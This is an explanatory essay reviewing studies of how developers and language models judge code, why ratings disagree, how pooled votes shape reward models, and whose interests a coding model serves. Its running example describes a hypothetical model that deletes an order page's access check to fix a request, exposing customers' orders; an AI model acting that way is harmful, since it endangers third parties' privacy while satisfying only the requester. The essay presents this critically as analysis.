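In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) studied four qualities: the number of comments, modularity (how far the code is split into functions and modules), complexity (how running time and memory use grow with the input) and readability. They built 2,944 pairs of working Python snippets, each pair solving one problem in two ways. For comments and modularity, they took existing code that scored low, had a language model write a version that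 scored high, and checked that version by hand. The pairs for complexity and readability came from public collections of code written by people.

The raters were 73 experts with a background in software engineering and a degree in computer science. To qualify, they had to judge eight pairs without a mistake, for example by identifying the snippet with more comments. In the main task, they saw the problem, both snippets and a label for each, such as "minimal commenting". They rated which snippet they would choose in their daily work on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B), with no neutral option. Three experts rated each pair.

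In one pair of snippets that generate Fibonacci numbers, snippet A has a single comment, while B explains nearly every step. The three experts rated the pair 5, 1 and 1. Compared two at a time, their ratings differ by 4, 4 and 0, an average of 2.67. Over all pairs of snippets, the average difference between two experts was 1.74. It was largest for comments (1.93), followed by modularity (1.81), complexity (1.67) and readability (1.49).

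### What random ratings would look like

Two people who picked ratings uniformly at random would differ by 1.94 on average. The experts' ratings were only about 10% closer than that overall, and hardly closer on comments.

This suggests wide disagreement, but uniform guessing may be the wrong baseline, because the experts may not have used every rating equally often. Random ratings would differ by 1.25 on average if the experts had used only 1 to 4, equally often, so a difference of 1.74 would mean more disagreement than chance, but if they had used only 0 and 5, equally often, the average would be 2.5, and 1.74 would show considerable agreement. A better baseline would come from shuffling the recorded ratings among the pairs and measuring the difference again. Mokhova and colleagues deliberately left out the standard agreement statistics, which make a similar correction, because they didn't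 want to treat a matter of taste as having a right answer.

Disagreement between people does not show that anyone's ratings are arbitrary. Suppose one expert always wants few comments and another always wants many. Their ratings would differ by 5 on every pair about comments, but anyone who knew their habits could predict both ratings. To find out how stable a person's preferences are, researchers would need to look at each expert's ratings separately and preferably ask about some pairs twice.

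Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same pairs, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the experts', which is some evidence that the experts' ratings are more than noise. Part of this correlation may come from broad tendencies, such as a liking for faster code, but even those are preferences many of the experts share.

The comments in the test may also have affected the result. In the Fibonacci pair, several of B's comments only restate the line below them. An expert who rejects those might still welcome a comment that explains an unusual decision.

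### How models choose between the same snippets

Mokhova and colleagues also tested whether 13 models had consistent preferences. In one conversation, a model chose between two descriptions, such as minimal and extensive commenting, and in another it chose between the two snippets. The researchers then repeated the test with the order of the options reversed. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Same choice in words and in code | Same choice after swapping the order |
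|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 25% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 55% |
| Llama 3 70B | 68% | 55% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90% | 0% |

Random answers would score about 50% in both columns. GPT-5 mini, which the paper calls GPT-5, contradicted itself more often than random answers would, choosing one option in words and the opposite in code three times out of four. Qwen3 8B picked the same letter every time, whatever the letter stood for, so it looks consistent only until the order changes. Asking both questions in one conversation, or giving two worked examples, made some models' choices in words and code match more often but did little to reduce their sensitivity to order.

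The prompt in this test was about the model's own preference and didn't mention a user, so a model that fails might still write few comments when a developer asks for few. The experts didn't take the same test, and some developers who say they like thorough comments might also choose the snippet without them.

Five of the models then rated the pairs on the experts' scale. GPT-5 mini came closest to the experts' overall spread of ratings, with comments as the main exception, but its ratings of individual pairs often differed from theirs. A model could match the spread perfectly even if it assigned the experts' ratings to the pairs in random order. On average, GPT-5 mini's rating was 1.85 away from the mean of the three experts' ratings, compared with 1.25 for the closest model, Qwen3-Coder-30B.

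The model's 1.25 and the experts' 1.74 don't show that the model agrees with developers better than they agree with each other, because the 1.25 is a distance from the experts' mean and the 1.74 is a distance between two experts. A mean of three ratings tends to lie near the middle of the scale, so a middling rating can be close to it even when the experts disagree. On the Fibonacci pair, GPT-5 mini gave a 3, which is only 0.67 from the experts' mean of 2.33, although none of them gave a rating close to 3. A model that answered 2 every time would be 0.89 from the mean, on average, even if the experts had rated at random. A fair comparison would measure how far each expert is from the mean of the other two, and how far the model is from that same mean.

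### Readable to whom?

Other researchers have asked developers to rate single pieces of code for readability. In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024), 390 Java programmers judged 120 short programs written by ChatGPT. They first rated each program on 12 related qualities, such as naming and nesting, so that everyone would consider the same things. Agreement was still low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

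Alpha can be low even when people often give the same answer. The majority judged most of the programs readable, so answers would often match by chance. If programmers called code readable 80% of the time, for example, random answers at that rate would match in 68% of cases, and an alpha of 0.14 would mean that real answers matched in about 72%.

The same group at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, then tried a more uniform set of raters. In *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability*, Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues (2024) showed 30 of the AI-written programs to ten of the company's Java developers, who had worked on a shared codebase. This time they measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which came to 0.78, usually considered good. They think the developers' shared background may explain the difference, and suggest that a model might be able to match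 one company's taste even if it can't match everyone's.

That is plausible, but 0.78 and 0.14 are on different scales. An intraclass correlation can measure the reliability of one rater or of the average of all ten, which is higher. If 0.78 is for the average, the value for a single developer is only about 0.26. The second study also had every developer rate the same programs, while participants in the first rated about seven each. The shared codebase may therefore matter less than it appears to from the raw numbers.

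### Disagreement in code review

Reviewers of real changes know the project and have to reach a decision, but they still sometimes disagree. In *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores*, Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues (2021) examined 49,694 reviews from OpenStack and Qt, two large open-source communities where reviewers score changes from −2 to +2. Between 15% and 37% of the revisions they studied received both positive and negative scores. In one Qt case, one reviewer approved a change with +2 and another blocked it with −2 because it didn't cover enough. The two argued for five days without agreeing. A month later, the change's author abandoned it and never submitted another to that project.

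The projects eventually merged 71% of the changes whose positive and negative scores were equally strong. When they abandoned a change with strongly opposed scores, the reason was more often outside the code, such as the release schedule or someone else's work on the same problem. So the result of a review can depend on when it takes place, which may be one reason METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of changes that their own projects had once merged.

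Experts also disagree about code review comments. For *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three of them sorted 60 review comments into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise. Pairs of experts agreed on 48% to 75% of the comments, even though whether a review comment has found a bug should be less a matter of taste than how many code comments a function needs.

### Experience, projects and tasks

In the study with 390 programmers, agreement was low within every level of experience, with an alpha of 0.04 among beginners, 0.10 among intermediate programmers and 0.16 among advanced ones. Mixing beginners with experts is therefore probably not the main source of disagreement, because each group would then have agreed much better internally.

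*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) compared 54 people without programming training, 54 novices and 54 professional developers. All of them practised vibe coding, which means building software by describing it to a model, often without reading the code line by line. The three groups gave similar answers about the quality of the resulting code. They tended to agree that it is useful for quick prototypes but often flawed, and that it can also be clean and well structured.

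The groups differed more in what they did about it. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only people who never do were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely to ask the model again instead of debugging, and to give up because they couldn't understand the code. Once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how much and how long people had used vibe coding, and how much they programmed without it, the group people belonged to no longer predicted these habits. People who programmed more without vibe coding checked more.

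The answers about quality are general opinions, and each person had different code in mind, so they don't show that the groups would choose the same program. A professional who reads the code might prefer Program A to Program B, while a non-developer who only tries out the shop's order page would have no reason to. The group labels are also rough, since 25 of the 96 people whom the researchers had asked about their experience four weeks earlier now put themselves in a different group.

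Developers may also disagree because they have different projects in mind. Before collecting the ratings, Mokhova and colleagues surveyed 25 engineers, whose answers indicated that the right choice on all four qualities depends partly on the requirements of the company or project. The 73 experts had only the snippets and a short description of the problem, so each had to imagine a project. Someone who maintains banking software may imagine a different one from someone who writes scripts for a single use.

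Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, measured how well outsiders can predict a developer's choice. Annotators looked at pairs of AI-written answers from which a developer had already picked one. The majority of annotators made the same choice as the developer on 25 of 30 pairs of code completions, 21 of 30 pairs of chat answers and 20 of 30 pairs of edits to existing code. Guessing would match about 15 of 30, and would match 20 or more about one time in twenty. The developers may have known things about their projects that the annotators couldn't see. With so few pairs, the differences between the three types could also be due to chance.

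Preferences also seemed to depend on the type of work, as the shifting win rates in Copilot Arena had suggested. In chat, people preferred shorter explanations and answers that fitted their situation, while for edits they wanted precise changes. But the votes came from different people on different platforms, so it isn't certain that an individual developer's preferences change from task to task. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 sources and found few comparisons between types of task.

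### Taste, circumstances and error

Two developers can disagree because they like different things, because they have different projects in mind, or because one of them has made a mistake. A rating alone doesn't show which. In one of Mokhova and colleagues' pairs, both functions find the longest sequence of characters that two strings share in the same order, but one takes exponentially longer as the strings grow. The experts rated the pair 2, 3 and 5, on a scale where 5 means a strong preference for the faster function. The expert who gave 2 apparently liked the slower function's comments. Choosing the slower function for its comments is reasonable in a lesson with six-letter words, but it would be a mistake in a program that compares long documents.

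Even researchers can find it hard to say whose preference is wrong. Mokhova and colleagues criticise GPT-5 mini for strongly preferring bubble sort, which is slow on long lists, to merge sort, but two of the three experts had also leaned towards bubble sort.

In *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) looked for mistakes in two older collections of readability ratings, most of them by students. They drew 384 pairs of ratings from each collection, each pair given by one person to two different pieces of code. Reviewers called a pair contradictory only if they could find no reason in the code for the difference between the ratings, not even one they disagreed with. They found 32% of the pairs in one collection and 23% in the other contradictory. The reviewers may have missed some reasons, but a good part of what looks like a difference in taste is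 probably careless or unstable rating.

Mistakes still don't explain all the disagreement between developers' ratings. Vitale and colleagues calculated that a predictor that correctly gave the most common verdict on every piece of code would identify, on average, only 42% to 49% of the cases in which an individual developer called code unreadable. They then gave GPT-4o three of a developer's own ratings as examples, to tailor its predictions to that person, but overall it did no better than an older model that ignored individual differences. Three examples may be too few, especially if one is a mistake.

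Developers agree more when a program's faults are visible. The two programmers who rechecked BigCodeArena's votes by running the code made the same choice 83% of the time. Zhuo and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to the task being interactive, since people who try different things in an application can form different preferences.

An experiment could separate the three causes better than existing data can. Developers would rate the same pairs twice, a few weeks apart, then a third time after reading a description of the project the code is for. Ratings that changed between the first two rounds would suggest error or unstable preferences. If developers agreed more after reading the description, they had probably been imagining different projects. Any steady disagreement that remained would be the best evidence of a real difference in taste.

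## Whose preferences should count

When developers disagree about a program because their tastes differ, a company that trains a model on their feedback has to decide whose taste the model should learn. The code also affects other people, most of whom never see it or vote on it.

### A quick fix and the people it affects

Suppose the online shop's support staff can't open customers' order pages, because the code contains this check:

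```
if order.customer != current_user:
    return "Not found"
```

A developer asks a model to make an order page work for support staff, and the model deletes the two-line access check. The developer logs in with a support account, sees the page and accepts the change. Now anyone with an account can read other people's orders by changing the number in the web address. A better fix would have kept the check and added an exception for support staff.

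The developer got the quick repair they wanted. A reviewer who approves the change shares responsibility for it. The employer gets a working support desk but may have to pay for a data leak. Whoever maintains the code next year may not know that the page ever had a check. The shop's customers lose some privacy, and so do people who have never used the shop, such as someone whose address is in an order because a friend sent them a present.

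If the company trains its model on accepted changes, the developer's click counts in favour of the deletion, and nobody else's interests count. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the broader question of whether the makers of AI assistants should consider only the user or also the preferences, goals and well-being of other people.

### Six things a model could aim at

Even for a single user, "what the developer wants" can mean several things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible aims. The last column of the table applies them to the order page.

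| Aim | Meaning | What the model should do in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person literally asks for | Either fix will do, since both let support staff in |
| Intentions | What the person means | Keep the check for everyone else, if the developer took that for granted |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | Delete the check, if the developer usually accepts such fixes |
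| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Keep the check, unless the developer knows the risk and doesn't care |
| Interests | What is best for the person | Keep the check, if a leak would harm the developer's career |
| Values | What is morally right, as the person or society defines it | Keep the check, because customers have a claim to privacy |

When the model serves one developer, the first five aims protect customers only if the developer happens to care about them or would suffer from a leak. Aiming at values takes customers into account directly, but somebody has to choose the values. Gabriel argues for a fair way of choosing principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept, rather than trying to find the one true moral theory and build it into machines.

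### What pooling votes does

Companies rarely choose principles for code this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers of language models almost always train on preferences pooled from many people. Pooling favours some people over others, even though it looks neutral.

Suppose a hundred developers vote on whether a model should write heavy or light comments. Compared with light commenting, heavy commenting benefits 60 of them by 1 unit each and harms the other 40 by 3 units each. The average effect is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so heavy commenting does more harm than good. It still wins 60% of the votes, and a reward model trained on those votes will score it higher. If the 40 developers lost only 1 unit each, the average effect would be +0.2, but the votes would be the same, because they record only which option each developer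 prefers, not how much it matters to them.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what this kind of training does in general. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who is voting. They prove that if the training data covers every pair of options equally, and there is enough of it, a reward model based on the Bradley-Terry formula ranks the options by their Borda count:

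Borda count of a = average, over the other options b, of the probability that a beats b

The name comes from a voting rule in which voters rank all the options and give each one a point for every option they placed below it. With two options, the result is the same as a majority vote, but with three it can be different. Suppose the 60 developers rank heavy commenting first, moderate second and light last, while the other 40 rank moderate first, light second and heavy last.

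| Style | Votes won against the other two styles | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 60% against moderate, 60% against light | 60% |
| Moderate | 40% against heavy, 100% against light | 70% |
| Light | 40% against heavy, 0% against moderate | 20% |

Moderate commenting comes first, even though 60 of the 100 developers prefer heavy commenting. That may be a sensible compromise, since moderate is everybody's first or second choice. But it wins only because light commenting was also an option. Without the light option, heavy would beat moderate 60 to 40. A company can therefore change which style its model learns by changing which programs it shows to voters.

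The rule also gives people a reason to vote dishonestly. If the 60 developers claimed to prefer light commenting to moderate, moderate would fall to 40% and light would rise to 50%, so heavy would win with 60%. A developer who accepts a completion while working is unlikely to plan like this, but a paid annotator with strong views might.

A better formula can't fully solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by their average value to people using only people's choices between pairs. Those choices give the right order under some conditions, roughly when people's views vary in the same way for every option, but the comments example doesn't meet them. A company could average ratings instead, but it would have to assume that one developer's 3 means the same as another's, and people with extreme views would have the most influence.

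The hidden context can also be the criterion that people used. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied votes on chat answers, half about which answer was more helpful and half about which was less harmful. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on all the votes preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the votes about harm. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, and ranked the answers by the low end of the range. One version cut the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, while its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model trained on all the votes.

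The experiment didn't involve code, but votes on code can mix criteria in the same way. One developer may vote for the order page that works, and another for the one that keeps customers' data private. A single score hides this conflict, which a range of scores would at least reveal.

### Following the user, or someone who knows more

There are good reasons to do what the user wants. Users know what the code is for, which an outside judge often doesn't, and they usually have to live with the result. If someone wants a private script without comments, nobody else has much reason to object.

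Preference works less well as a measure when users can't see what is wrong with the code. Fawzy and colleagues cite research in which people rated AI-written code as more secure than it was, and in which people without training often missed errors even after an explicit warning. They found no study that directly measured whether experienced users are less overconfident. Their summary doesn't name the models that wrote the code, so the findings may not hold for current ones. But Kadam found that even leading agents often write code that works but is insecure, so there are still plenty of flaws for users to miss.

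A company could give more weight to experts. A security specialist would probably have noticed that the order page no longer checked who was making the request. But experts are better at judging what a change does than at deciding how much risk is worth taking. The specialist might want a week to review the page when the support desk needs it today, and security expertise doesn't settle which of them should give way. On matters of taste, experts also disagree with each other, as the ratings collected by Mokhova and colleagues show.

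Or the company could still defer to the developer, but count what they would want if they knew more. This could be as simple as telling the developer what the deleted lines did and asking again. If the developer then changes their mind, the original choice was a mistake, and the model shouldn't learn from it.

Developers can also judge code better after working with it for a while. Fawzy and colleagues cite a study of open-source projects that adopted an AI coding agent. Development was faster at first, but the code became more complex and drew more warnings from automatic checks, and these changes were associated with slower development later. A developer on such a project might approve of the agent's code in the first month and regret it by the end of the year.

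However, training on informed preferences requires someone to estimate what people would have wanted, and the estimate may reflect that person's own views. Gabriel adds that a rational and fully informed person can still want something harmful. A developer who is about to leave the shop might understand what the deletion does and want it anyway, because it gets the job done quickly.

Later preferences aren't always better informed. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may come to accept deprivation more easily. Developers could similarly stop minding wordy code after a year of reading it, but that wouldn't show the code was good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that an AI system that tries to satisfy people's current preferences may end up changing them.

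### The norms of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, more radically, that an AI system should aim to meet the standards appropriate to its role rather than anyone's preferences. For a general-purpose assistant, this means acting as a good assistant would. It shouldn't assume that it knows what someone wants, and it should leave hard choices to them. It should put a person's deeper values ahead of a hasty request and respect other people's interests.

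Under these standards, the model would write as few comments as the developer likes, because that is the developer's choice. On the order page, it would keep the check, add the exception for support staff and explain why. If the developer insisted on deleting the check, the model might refuse.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think existing training methods already work partly like this. Annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would personally enjoy it. Their choices are evidence about a standard, and the standard may be more important than the choices. METR's maintainers similarly judged whether a change was fit to merge.

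Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards, ideally arriving at rules that nobody could reasonably reject. They need not have equal influence on every question. For example, copyright holders could have a veto over whether a model reproduces their stories, even if most users might like it to. For harmful outputs, a company might give priority to the people most directly affected, who also tend to know more about the harm. If people seriously disagree, it might even follow only the person with the strongest objection.

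Under that last rule, the hundred developers would get light commenting, because heavy commenting leaves the worst-off developers with −3 and light commenting leaves nobody below 0. But they would still get light commenting if 99 of them gained from heavy commenting and one hated it. The rule makes more sense for protecting customers' addresses than for settling matters of taste.

People may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a model can follow rules people would have agreed to if they had negotiated. Where a system hardly affects anyone else, each group can use its own system. In their view, disagreement becomes dangerous mainly when one person's use of AI seriously harms others. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) makes a related proposal that AI systems approximate the agreement people would reach through a fair process, because working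 out the full agreement would often take too many resources.

The problem with imagined agreement is that the company training the model decides what people would agree to. This matters less when the answer is fairly obvious. It is hard to see why the shop's customers would agree to let strangers read their orders, but much less clear how much duplicated code a future maintainer would accept in exchange for faster work today.

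### Personal preferences in shared code

Much of the conflict over comments would disappear if the model adapted to each developer. The 60 who like heavy commenting would get it and gain 1 each, and the other 40 would get light commenting and lose nothing. The average effect would rise from −0.6 to +0.6.

This assumes that the model can find out what each developer likes. It could ask, but inferring the answer from a few past ratings seems harder, judging by Vitale and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o.

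Personalisation also works best when people don't share their code. If two of the shop's developers maintain the same file, each with a model that follows their personal taste, half the file might have comments explaining every step and the other half almost none. Both developers, and anyone who joins later, would have to read all of it.

Harm to others further limits which preferences should count. A model could easily learn and satisfy a developer's preference for quick fixes over secure ones, but the insecure code could harm other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept personalisation only as long as the assistant avoids harming or endangering others.

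### Letting each project write its rules

A software project already has to settle some disagreements, because its members work on the same code. It can write the results down for AI agents in an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. This is an ordinary text file in the project's main folder, and the agent's software adds its contents to what the model reads when it starts work. The shop's file might contain these lines:

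```
- Reuse the helpers in orders/ instead of copying their code.
- Comment only on decisions that the code doesn't explain.
- Never remove an access check. Ask first if a task seems to need it.
```

Program B breaks the rule about helpers, and the quick fix to the order page breaks the rule about access checks. Neither rule requires the model to guess an individual developer's taste.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* that more than 60,000 public projects have such files. They tested whether the files help agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written one. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each attempted the tasks without a file, with the developers' file and with a file written by an AI agent.

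Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, and the AI-written ones lowered it by 2%. Chance could easily explain either change, but probably not the difference between the two kinds of file. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench, AI-written files made almost no difference to success. They raised the cost by 20% on those tasks and 23% on the others. Gloaguen and colleagues report that agents generally followed the instructions, which led them to explore and test more, but that general descriptions of the project didn't help. They advise developers to include only necessary instructions that aren't already in the project's documentation.

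Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller study with newer models, using up to 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the tests in 53.3% of runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while GPT-5.5 went from 58.8% to 56.9%. These results can't rule out a useful effect, because Khatri calculates that a study of this size would detect a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time. Khatri also found that attempts that had narrowly failed needed better programming more than extra facts about the project.

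One file did seem to change how an agent worked. The developers of opshin, a compiler, warned in it that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its instructions, Claude ran the full suite 2.44 times per attempt on average, down from 3.67 without it, and finished about 23% sooner. GPT-5.5 didn't become faster. Khatri found this pattern only after looking through the results, so it needs a separate experiment.

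He also cites a study by Lulla and colleagues in which instruction files reduced running time and the amount of text the agent produced. Khatri suggests that results differ partly because studies use different agents, and that tasks too easy for one agent may be hard enough to test another. The choice of agent can't fully explain the disagreement, because Gloaguen and colleagues tested agents from several companies and average costs rose for all of them.

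Both studies mainly measured whether the code passed tests, so they don't show that instruction files fail to convey a project's preferences. Gloaguen and colleagues designed their tests to accept any solution that does what the task describes. If an instruction file had led an agent to write Program A instead of Program B, the success rate wouldn't have changed.

The results of *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* and *ANCHOR* suggest that a written rule makes an agent more likely to behave as preferred but doesn't guarantee it. For something as important as an access check, the shop would also want a test that logs in as one customer and tries to open another's order.

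Project rules also have a political weakness, because the project's developers or their employer usually write them and customers have no say. Nothing prevents a shop from adopting the rule "before a launch, prefer the quickest fix". A project can reasonably decide how many comments its code should have, but that doesn't entitle it to decide what happens to a customer's address. Gabriel describes an approach in which people may direct an AI system as they like within limits that protect others. For code, personal taste could apply within the project's rules, and those rules could apply within limits set on behalf of people outside the project.

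### What data can settle

Some of this dispute is about facts. For instance, nobody seems to know whether the code that developers vote for takes less work to maintain. A company could ask developers to choose between two working versions of a change, then merge one at random, regardless of their choice, and record the hours people spent correcting and extending the merged version over the next year. If the preferred versions needed less work, the company could use votes as an early sign of maintenance costs. If they didn't, votes might still show what developers enjoy reading, but a team that wants to save money would need another measure.

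Suppose the study found that one version saves the person who asked for it an hour but adds three hours of work for later maintainers. That version is worse in total hours, but judging it by the total assumes that an hour matters equally whoever spends it and whenever they spend it. A shop that may go out of business next month could reasonably reject that assumption. The order page is an even harder case, because the quick fix saves time but reduces privacy, and the two aren't measured in the same unit. A survey could show how much privacy most people would trade for the time saved, but not that customers who would refuse that trade have to accept it.

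Gabriel argues that studying what people do or believe can't tell us what they ought to do, because they may be mistaken. If nine in ten developers accepted deleting the access check, a model that learned to delete such checks would match their preferences very well, but the shop's customers would have as much reason to object as before.
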